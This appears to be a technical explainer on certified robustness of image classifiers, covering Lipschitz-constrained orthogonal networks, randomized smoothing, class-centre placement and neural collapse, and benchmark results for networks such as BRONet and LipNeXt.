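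Even the product bound can be too small if its spectral norms are estimates. The usual way to calculate a spectral norm is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v of length 1, then repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv and rescales the result to length 1. The vector turns toward the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm from below. Scaman and Virmaux extended the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They obtained WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖², which avoids constructing the full matrix.

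Power iteration always approaches the spectral norm from below, because no vector of length 1 can be stretched by more than that norm. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early gives a value of L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. They recommend Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix. It starts with G₀ = W and repeatedly sets G_{t+1} = G_tᵀG_t, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm of G_t is never smaller than the spectral norm of W. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, the two methods compare as follows, with power iteration starting from equal coordinates.

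| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

The errors multiply across layers. In a network with ten such layers, stopping after one step of power iteration makes the certified radius 25 percent too large. One step of Gram iteration makes it 14 percent too small, so the guarantee still holds.

### Orthogonal layers

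If no layer can stretch a distance, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is at most 1, so this bound needs no further estimation. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But this turns diag(2, ½) into diag(1, ¼), which shrinks the second coordinate to a quarter of its size. Over many layers, such shrinking removes differences between inputs and leaves small margins.

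Orthogonal weight matrices avoid the problem. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Then ‖Qv‖² = vᵀQᵀQv = ‖v‖², so a linear layer that multiplies its input by Q preserves the length of every vector v.

One way to produce such a matrix from unrestricted numbers is the matrix exponential. Start with any square matrix θ and subtract its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

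$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.7\\0.2&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\theta-\theta^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Transposing A changes its sign. Then put A into the exponential series:

$$\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\cdots\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.878&0.479\\-0.479&0.878\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. In any number of dimensions, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. The layer uses exp(A) as its weight matrix, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1 for any θ. Training can therefore adjust the entries of θ by ordinary gradient descent without changing that constant.

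A computer has to cut the series short. Stopping after the A² term in this example gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.008. The Cayley transform, (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, gives an orthogonal matrix without a series but requires a matrix inverse. Neither construction can produce every orthogonal matrix. The exponential can't produce a reflection, and, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform can't produce any matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn of the plane.

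Both methods need extra computation for convolutions. The exponential version applies a truncated series of convolutions to every input, so the network can't calculate the weights once and store them. The Cayley version uses the Fourier transform to turn a circular convolution into one small matrix for each spatial frequency, then makes each matrix orthogonal. Every layer therefore has to transform its input and then transform the result back.

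### Three ways to impose the constraint

Constructions like these are parameterisations, in which training adjusts free parameters and a fixed formula converts them into allowed weights. Brau and colleagues compare them with penalties and with optimisation on the orthogonal manifold, the curved surface formed by all orthogonal matrices.

| Method | What training adjusts | Is each layer's constant at most 1? | Main cost |
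|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Ordinary weights | Only approximately | A separate calculation of L before certifying |
| Parameterisation | Free parameters θ | Yes, if the formula is exact | Evaluating the formula at every training step |
| Manifold optimisation | Orthogonal weights | Yes, if every update is exact | A special update rule, so far only for matrices |

An orthogonality penalty adds a term such as (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. With a suitable step size, a training step on this term alone is the same as one step of Björck orthogonalisation, a standard method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each singular value s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.8 rises to 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But the classification loss also changes the weights, so the final matrices may not be exactly orthogonal. If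 the largest singular value is 1.02 in each of 50 layers, the product of these values is about 2.7. A penalty can therefore help produce a network with a small Lipschitz constant, but the certificate still needs a safe upper bound on that constant.

Manifold optimisation starts with an orthogonal weight matrix W and keeps it orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary gradient step would make W non-orthogonal, so the method first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the surface formed by the orthogonal matrices. It then multiplies W by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when transposed). This exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the new W is too.

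The advantage over a parameterisation is that the exponent is only as large as a single training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore cuts the series short with very little error. It stops after the A² term when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, adds one or two more terms for larger steps, and calculates the full exponential only when the norm is at least 1. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, stopping after A² changes lengths by only about one part in a billion. These errors accumulate over thousands of updates, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

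No one has found an update rule of this kind that works directly on convolutions. Hu and colleagues avoid convolutions by shifting some of the features one position sideways or up and down, which mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image. A circular shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every distance. They proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The saved computation allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. A pass through the data took 8.9 minutes for their one-billion-parameter network, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier 86-million-parameter network that used Fourier transforms.

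### Why the activation function matters

Once the linear layers preserve length, the activation function becomes the main limitation. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it loses information by mapping every negative number to zero. For example, |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a 1-Lipschitz network should be able to compute it. The obvious ReLU network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose first layer turns x into (x, −x) and whose second adds the two activated values. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so keeping both norms within 1 means dividing the output by 2. The best symmetric result with one hidden layer is therefore |x|/2, and halving a score while L stays at 1 also halves the certified radius.

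GroupSort, an activation function that Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides the numbers in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it keeps the length of the vector, and it never moves two vectors farther apart. With GroupSort, a network can compute |x| exactly using two linear layers that each have a spectral norm of 1. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2.

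Anil and colleagues proved that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof limits weights by the ℓ∞ norm, and that it isn't obvious that it extends to the ℓ2 norm used for most certificates. LipNeXt uses a related function that takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. This function can reproduce sorting in pairs when combined with a suitable rotation before and after it.

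A residual layer, which adds its input back to its output, makes ReLU usable again. One example is

$$x \;\mapsto\; x-\frac{2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+c),$$

where θ is any weight matrix and c an offset. The ReLU term has a slope between 0 and 2 in every direction, so subtracting it from x leaves a slope between −1 and 1. With a single input, θ = −1 and c = 0, the layer computes x + 2ReLU(−x), which is |x|. Davide Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Like the result for sorting, theirs applies to functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues describe the case of several outputs as open.

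### Why standard attention has no global constant

Language models and many recent image models rely on attention layers. An attention layer receives a list of tokens, such as words or image patches, each represented by a vector. For each token, it outputs a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that depend on the dot products between them. The input therefore affects both the weights and the vectors they multiply.

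A small case shows how the slope grows without limit. Let the tokens be the single numbers q, c and −c, and set all the layer's weight matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

$$\frac{q\,e^{q^2}+c\,e^{qc}-c\,e^{-qc}}{e^{q^2}+e^{qc}+e^{-qc}} .$$

At q = 0, this changes at a rate of (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100. The rate grows without limit as c increases, so no single L works for all inputs. If the inputs can't exceed a fixed size, a finite constant exists, but it can be very large.

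One of the replacements Brau and colleagues describe uses the negative squared distance between tokens instead of the dot product. This gives a finite constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. A lighter method rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer from 2023, replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors instead of their size. It also changes layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread and can magnify differences without limit when the numbers in a token are almost equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stable training than for certification.

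### Smoothing the classifier

Randomized smoothing does not require a Lipschitz constant for the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The robustness guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network's prediction on the clean input. The method works with any base classifier, including a transformer or a nearest-centre classifier with an unconstrained encoder.

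Let p_A(x) be the share of votes that class A would receive with unlimited samples. The method works because the transformed share Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, as Hadi Salman and colleagues proved in 2019. To see where 1/σ comes from, suppose class A covers everything on one side of a flat boundary at distance b from the input. Then p_A = Φ(b/σ), so the transformed share is b/σ, and moving the input a distance r straight toward the boundary lowers it by exactly r/σ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the share falls no faster for a region of any other shape that starts with the same share.

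Now let A be the class with the most votes and B the runner-up. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. Class A stays ahead as long as the sum of these changes, 2‖δ‖/σ, is smaller than the original gap. The certified radius is therefore

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

No other class can overtake A either, since each starts with no more votes than B. Suppose σ is 0.5, class A gets 90 percent of the votes and class B gets 6 percent. The transformed shares are 1.28 and −1.55, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.84 = 0.71. Many implementations estimate only p_A and count all the remaining votes toward one other class. The formula then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.64.

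The shares in the formula are exact probabilities, but a computer can only estimate them by sampling, so the certificate must use a cautious lower limit for p_A. This caps the radius even when the vote is unanimous. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9 percent confidence, the certified radius is 0.75 for 100 unanimous votes, 1.23 for 1,000, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in votes, and so in computing time, adds less than the one before. More noise would raise these figures, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

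Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) reported certification times in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 samples took about 7 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a network that combined an image transformer with a noise-removing model. In a separate test on a smaller network with a built-in Lipschitz constant, smoothing with 10,000 samples took 0.9 seconds per image, while the ordinary Lipschitz certificate took 0.004 seconds.

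Their main result is that smoothing works better when the base network also has a small Lipschitz constant. One reason is that a less variable score needs fewer samples for the same precision. If a class score has Lipschitz constant L, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits its variance under the noise to at most σ²L². To benefit from this, the method has to average scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes, because a vote jumps from 0 to 1 and can have a variance as high as 0.25. At σ = 0.25, a score with L = 0.4 has a variance of at most 0.01. With 10,000 samples and 99.9 percent confidence, the safety correction from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the measured variance, falls from 0.021 at a variance of 0.25 to about 0.006 at a variance of 0.01.

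Averaged scores usually have smaller margins than votes, because they don't give all the weight to the leading class. Delattre and colleagues therefore try several ways of converting scores, from soft averages to plain votes, on a small preliminary sample. They keep the one with the largest radius and draw fresh samples for the certificate. Applying this method to the transformer-based network without retraining raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 58.3 to 60.2 percent and added almost no computing time.

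The second reason is geometric. Averaging over noise limits the slope of a score between 0 and 1 to 1/(σ√(2π)), and it can't increase the score's own constant L. Delattre and colleagues proved a combined limit that is smaller than both:

$$L\;\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt2\,L\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of Φ. With σ = 0.4 and L = 1, each of the separate limits is about 1 and the combined limit is 0.79. The reduction of 21 percent is the largest possible, and it makes the certified radius about 26 percent larger.

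They compared the combined limit with each limit alone on a CIFAR-10 network with a built-in constant of 5, using the same kind of margin certificate each time. At radius 0.25, the built-in constant alone certified 27.2 percent of the test images, the smoothing limit alone 28.2 percent, and the combined limit 39.1 percent. The combined result depends on 10,000 noisy copies per image and carries a 0.1 percent risk of error, whereas the certificate from the built-in constant has no sampling error.

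## How to train for larger guaranteed radii and where to place the class centres

The centre-gap bound and the composition rule together guarantee an input radius of at least

$$\frac{\Delta/2-r}{L},$$

where r is the distance from an image's features to their class centre. Training can raise this ratio by moving the centres apart, by pulling features toward their centres, or by making the encoder stretch distances less. The difficulty is that a change which improves one of these quantities often worsens another.

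### Why a wider gap is not enough

Doubling every feature and every centre doubles Δ and r but also doubles L, so the ratio stays the same, as in the earlier rescaling example. A training method that rewards only a large gap can therefore increase the gap without making the classifier more robust.

Lengthening the centres while leaving the encoder alone doesn't help either. If all the centres have the same length, the exact distance formula simplifies to

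$$b_j(z)=\frac{(\mu_y-\mu_j)\cdot z}{\lVert\mu_y-\mu_j\rVert}.$$

Multiplying every centre by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator by ten, so the boundaries do not move, and only the directions of the centres matter.

A wider gap between class centres increases the guaranteed radius if L stays fixed, but the distance between images limits the increase. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, and each has features within r of its own centre, then their features are at least Δ − 2r apart. The encoder can separate them by at most LD, so Δ − 2r ≤ LD. Dividing by 2L shows that the guaranteed radius, (Δ − 2r)/(2L), is at most D/2, wherever the centres are.

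### The simplex arrangement

Since only the directions matter, give all K centres length 1 and ask how far apart the closest two can be. The squared length of the sum of the centres can't be negative, so

$$0\;\le\;\Big\lVert\sum_k\mu_k\Big\rVert^2 = K+\sum_{i\ne j}\mu_i\cdot\mu_j .$$

The last sum has K(K − 1) terms, so their average is at least −1/(K − 1), and at least one pair has a dot product that large. The squared distance between two centres of length 1 is 2 − 2μ_i·μ_j. The closest pair is therefore no farther apart than

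$$\Delta_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{K-1}} .$$

Centres reach this limit only if every pair has a dot product of −1/(K − 1), which makes them the vertices of a regular simplex. For three classes this is an equilateral triangle, with centres at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), all 1.73 apart. For four classes it is a regular tetrahedron. For any K, one can build the simplex by taking the K points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, subtracting their average from each, and rescaling them to length 1.

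The simplex needs at least K − 1 features, just as three equidistant points need a plane and four need three-dimensional space. With fewer features, the gap between centres can be much smaller. The best arrangement of ten class centres in a plane is a regular decagon, whose neighbouring corners are 0.62 apart, compared with 1.49 for the simplex in nine dimensions.

With enough features, though, the simplex is only slightly better than placing the centres at right angles to each other, which puts them √2, or about 1.414, apart. The simplex increases this distance by 5 percent for 10 classes and by 0.05 percent, to 1.415, for 1,000 classes. Random directions also work fairly well. In 512 dimensions, the dot product of two random centres is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, so most pairs are between 1.3 and 1.5 apart. Once the centres are spread out, most of the remaining gains must come from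 r and L.

### Methods that fix or repel the centres

Several groups have nevertheless tried to obtain robustness by placing the class centres well. In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues fixed the class centres in advance at the centres of a Max-Mahalanobis distribution, which form a simplex, and trained the network to move each image's features toward the centre for its class. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2021) reports that this defence was ineffective against attacks that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later designed specifically for it.

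Serban and colleagues also choose the centres before training, but they do so by running 100 rounds of gradient descent on an objective that rewards large distances between centres. They then train a network to keep each image's features near its class centre. The objective doesn't limit how long the centres can become, and nothing in the method limits L. They expect the network to resist larger attacks because the distance between centres exceeds the attack size. But the distance between centres is measured between features and the attack size between images, so the two can't be compared without L.

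*Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* comes closer to the ratio. Alfarra and colleagues derive a radius with L in the denominator, but they train only for the numerator. Their method, ClusTR, removes the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, then trains with a clustering loss that pulls features toward the nearer of their class's two centres and pushes them away from the centres of other classes. On small synthetic problems, they estimated L closely and found that starting from a trained network gave larger radii than starting from random weights. For photographs, they used attacks to measure robustness instead.

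Both groups used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in many small steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping the total change within a limit. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It includes TRADES, an established method that trains on attacked images and penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and its attacked copy.

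| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% |
| Repulsive centres | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| ClusTR | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| ClusTR with a one-step version of TRADES | 91.0% | 74.0% |

The first clustering result has surprisingly high accuracy for a method that never trains on attacked images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under the same attack was 20.0 percent with repulsive centres and 52.4 percent with ClusTR and one-step TRADES.

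These figures may be well above the true robustness. Alfarra and colleagues also ran PGD on their clustering loss instead of the usual classification loss. This change alone reduced the 74.0 percent to 66.5 percent, and a similar result on photographs of house numbers fell from 84.8 to 78.8 percent. The standard attack had therefore missed many harmful perturbations, and a stronger attack might find more. Alfarra and colleagues decline to claim robustness beyond PGD.

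Serban and colleagues did not report an attack designed for their method, but they tested perturbations made on a different network, which left 72.5 percent accuracy. Since these did less damage than direct attacks, they conclude that their network does not have gradient masking, where gradients are not useful to an attacker. The test is some evidence for this, but it gives no lower limit on the distance to the boundary. Their results were also sensitive to training choices. With 200 output features instead of 100, accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 48.7 to 38.7 percent, although accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

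### Ordinary training already forms a simplex

Another reason to expect little from placing the centres by hand is that ordinary training tends to put them in the same positions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. They found a pattern they named neural collapse. The features of each class drew together around their mean, and the class means, measured from their common average, approached equal lengths and the simplex angles. The weights of the last layer lined up with these means, and the network's decisions came to agree with those of a nearest-centre classifier.

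The usual training loss helps to explain it. For an image of class y with scores F, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-(F_y-F_j)}\Big).$$

The loss falls as the right class's lead over the others grows, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the leads even after the network classifies every training image correctly. A network could enlarge them just by increasing its weights, but training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

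If the feature vectors and the last layer's class weight vectors have length at most 1, the average lead of a right class over a wrong one is at most K/(K − 1). A network reaches this limit for every pair of classes if all the features of a class lie at one corner of a simplex and the weights point to the same corners. Because the loss is convex, uneven leads with the same average would give a higher loss, so the collapsed simplex minimises the loss.

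This argument treats the features as numbers that training can choose freely, as if there were no encoder, so it doesn't involve L. Mathematical proofs of neural collapse often make the same simplification.

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse also makes networks more robust. For each combination of dataset and network, they attacked 100 test images and measured the size of the perturbations needed to cause misclassification, relative to the size of the image. This relative size rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch. The mean is much larger than the median, which suggests that a few combinations account for most of the improvement. The attack can miss smaller perturbations that cause misclassification, so the measurements don't establish a guaranteed radius.

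### Why attacks break the simplex

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the claim directly in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 until they had collapsed, then attacked the training images with PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Accuracy fell to zero and the simplex disappeared. The features had moved from the centre of the right class to the neighbourhood of a wrong one, rather than scattering. The attacked features that the networks assigned to each class had an average direction close to that class's original centre. For comparison, the angle between two centres in a ten-class simplex is 96 degrees.

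Su and colleagues then aimed each attack at a chosen class, so that every class received the same number of attacked images. All the attacks succeeded, and the averages of the attacked features again pointed in nearly the same directions as the original centres, though their lengths varied. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 on each colour value barely disturbed the simplex, although it was about as long as the longest perturbation the attack could use. This is another example of random perturbations having less effect than worst-case perturbations of similar length.

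The ratio explains how a collapsed network can be so fragile. Collapse makes r almost zero on the training images and makes Δ as large as it can be for centres of a given length. But it says nothing about how the encoder treats the space between the images, and L depends on that space too. In fact, the attacks put a limit on the guarantee. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size 8/255 to the 3,072 colour values has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. If it moves the features by the full gap, L must be at least Δ/1.74, and then

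$$\frac{\Delta}{2L}\;\le\;\frac{1.74}{2}=0.87 .$$

Training that pushes the class centres further apart does not increase the guaranteed radius if the Lipschitz constant L grows in proportion. If an attack can still move an input's output from one centre to another, L must be at least the distance between those centres divided by the size of the perturbation.

Collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. When Su and colleagues trained networks on attacked images, the clean and attacked features formed the same simplex, and a nearest-centre classifier based on it resisted the attacks. But networks trained with TRADES were also robust, even though their features varied roughly ten times as much and did not form a simplex.

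Measurements inside the ordinary network fit this explanation. A nearest-centre classifier built on the features of an early layer classified about 40 percent of the attacked images correctly, whereas one built on the last layer got almost none right. The perturbation seems to grow as it passes through the layers. However, the attacks targeted the whole network, so an attack aimed at the early layers could cause many more errors in a classifier built on them.

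### Losses for networks with a fixed constant

A 1-Lipschitz network has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1, so the score margin divided by √2 is a guaranteed radius. Brau and colleagues stress that knowing L doesn't make this radius large. Training also has to push the decision boundary away from the images, which ordinary cross-entropy does poorly.

A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its scores at will, so its margins stay small. With two classes, a target radius of 36/255, or 0.14, requires a margin of 0.14 × √2 = 0.2. The slope of the cross-entropy loss shows how strongly each image influences training. For an image with margin g, which is negative if the image is misclassified, the size of the slope is 1/(1 + e^g). This is 0.57 at a margin of −0.3 and 0.43 at a margin of 0.3. The second image already has the required guarantee, but it still influences training about three quarters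 as much as the first, which is misclassified.

A temperature corrects this by multiplying the scores by a constant inside the loss, which leaves the network and its Lipschitz constant unchanged. An offset subtracts a fixed amount from the right class's score during training, so an image counts as wrong until its margin exceeds that amount. The simpler hinge loss, max(0, m − g), keeps its full slope until the margin g reaches the target m, after which the slope is zero. The table shows each loss's slope in the example as a share of its largest possible slope, with a multiplier of 20 and the offset and hinge target both set to 0.2.

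| Image | Plain cross-entropy | With multiplier | With multiplier and offset | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, margin −0.3 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Right label but no guarantee at 0.14, margin 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Right label with guarantee, margin 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0 |

The multiplier alone makes training concentrate on misclassified images and neglect those classified correctly by a small margin. Adding the offset makes training account for those small-margin images too.

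GloRo networks, which Klas Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, get a similar effect from an extra class. (The GloRob network in the earlier comparison on handwritten digits is one of them.) Suppose class y has the highest score, and L_j is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_j. The score of the extra class is

$$\max_{j\ne y}\,\big(F_j+\varepsilon L_j\big),$$

which is the highest that any rival could climb, relative to y, under a perturbation of size ε. If the extra class wins, the network can't guarantee its answer at radius ε. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all K + 1 classes, and no training image ever belongs to the extra one. To reduce the loss, the network must therefore beat its rivals by enough to earn the guarantee. GloRo doesn't fix L in advance. Because L_j is part of the loss, training can improve either the margin or the constant, and rescaling the scores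 doesn't help an image to earn its guarantee. This makes it the most direct way of training for the ratio.

Logit annealing, from Bo-Han Lai and colleagues in 2025, uses an offset and a temperature, and also multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class after these adjustments. If the power is 5, the multiplier is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so an image has almost no effect on training once its margin is large enough. The idea is that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin, so training shouldn't use that capacity on images that already have one.

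All of these losses require choosing a target radius, and a larger target usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The choice of radius can matter as much as the design of the network.

### Certified accuracy of BRONet and LipNeXt

Lai and colleagues introduced logit annealing and BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network that builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. Hu and colleagues compared BRONet with LipNeXt, their convolution-free network. They trained LipNeXt with EMMA, a loss related to GloRo that adds an offset to every wrong class instead of only the highest-scoring one. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, which include an older network, AOL. All radii are ℓ2, and "generated images" are extra training images from a diffusion model.

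| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
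| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by two-thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 36/255, and changing every value by two steps gives one slightly larger than 108/255.

At similar sizes, LipNeXt has slightly higher certified robust accuracy than BRONet at every radius. Training on generated images makes a bigger difference than the choice between these two networks, raising BRONet's certified robust accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points. Without generated images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt improves its accuracy on clean images and at the smallest radius, but reduces it at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network has large margins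 on its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified robust accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is at least ten points lower.

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, and set the largest radius used in training to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify.

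| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Target radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
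| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt as three points better than earlier work at radius 36/255. It leads the BRONet that used generated images by only half a point, with 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images in this comparison and might also benefit from them. At radius 1 it leads by eight points, but its only comparison there is with LiResNet, a much smaller network.

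In the two-billion-parameter results, training for a larger radius lowered accuracy on clean images. The network trained for radius 1 classifies 41.0 percent of them correctly, 16 percentage points fewer than the same design trained for radius 36/255.

Larger networks still help. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Adding layers helped less, with a gain of 4.5 points from going from 8 to 64 layers at a fixed width and no further gain from doubling the depth to 128 layers.

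### Three classifiers with a sampled Lipschitz penalty

Building L into every layer restricts the design of the network. Khan and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative that adds a penalty to an ordinary encoder. For each training image x_i, the method draws a random perturbation δ_i from a Gaussian distribution and adds the following to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i\max\Big\{0,\;\lVert\varphi(x_i+\delta_i)-\varphi(x_i)\rVert^2-L^2\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

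The penalty is zero for a pair that the encoder stretches by no more than the target L. Computing the penalty takes one extra pass through the encoder per batch, whereas training on attacked images takes several forward and backward passes. Khan and colleagues used a target of 0.032 and a weight λ of 10.

They trained small convolutional encoders with and without the penalty, each together with an ordinary linear layer. They then froze the encoder and compared three classifiers on the same features: the linear layer; a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for boundaries with a wide margin on the training features; and GLVQ, the nearest-centre method from the earlier digit tests, with one centre per class. The GLVQ centres are images that the encoder maps to features, so a person can look at them.

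The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training images, and its images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Every result is an average over five splits of the training data. The table gives accuracy on clean images without and with the penalty.

| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% → 98.4% | 79.0% → 76.3% | 73.2% → 65.2% |
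| SVM | 98.3% → 98.5% | 78.8% → 76.8% | 78.1% → 68.4% |
| GLVQ | 97.8% → 98.1% | 79.2% → 76.5% | 76.4% → 67.2% |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but it reduced accuracy by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette. Part of the drop on Imagenette may come from slower training, because training stopped after 50 epochs for all the encoders.

Khan and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 53 percent accuracy under PGD and 81 percent under FGSM, while PGD reduced every classifier without the penalty to almost zero. At 0.40, the penalised GLVQ still kept 43 percent under FGSM.

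On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty was again the most robust. The paper is inconsistent about the other two classifiers, reporting a clear gain from the penalty under small attacks in its results section but no improvement in its discussion. On Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty did best under PGD while accuracy remained substantial. GLVQ with the penalty did best under FGSM at attack sizes of about 0.016 and above, but its accuracy was only 10.8 percent at the largest size, 0.067.

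In preliminary runs, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. The attack therefore partly optimised the penalty, which had no effect on the label, and the classifiers looked much more robust than they were.

The choice of classifier mattered more than the penalty. Even without the penalty, GLVQ resisted FGSM better than the other two on all three datasets. This is puzzling because GLVQ with one centre per class is itself a linear classifier, so the three differ only in where they put their boundaries. Some of the difference could come from the attacks, since FGSM and PGD used the GLVQ loss for GLVQ and cross-entropy for the others. Khan and colleagues expected GLVQ and the SVM to benefit equally, and they don't explain the difference.

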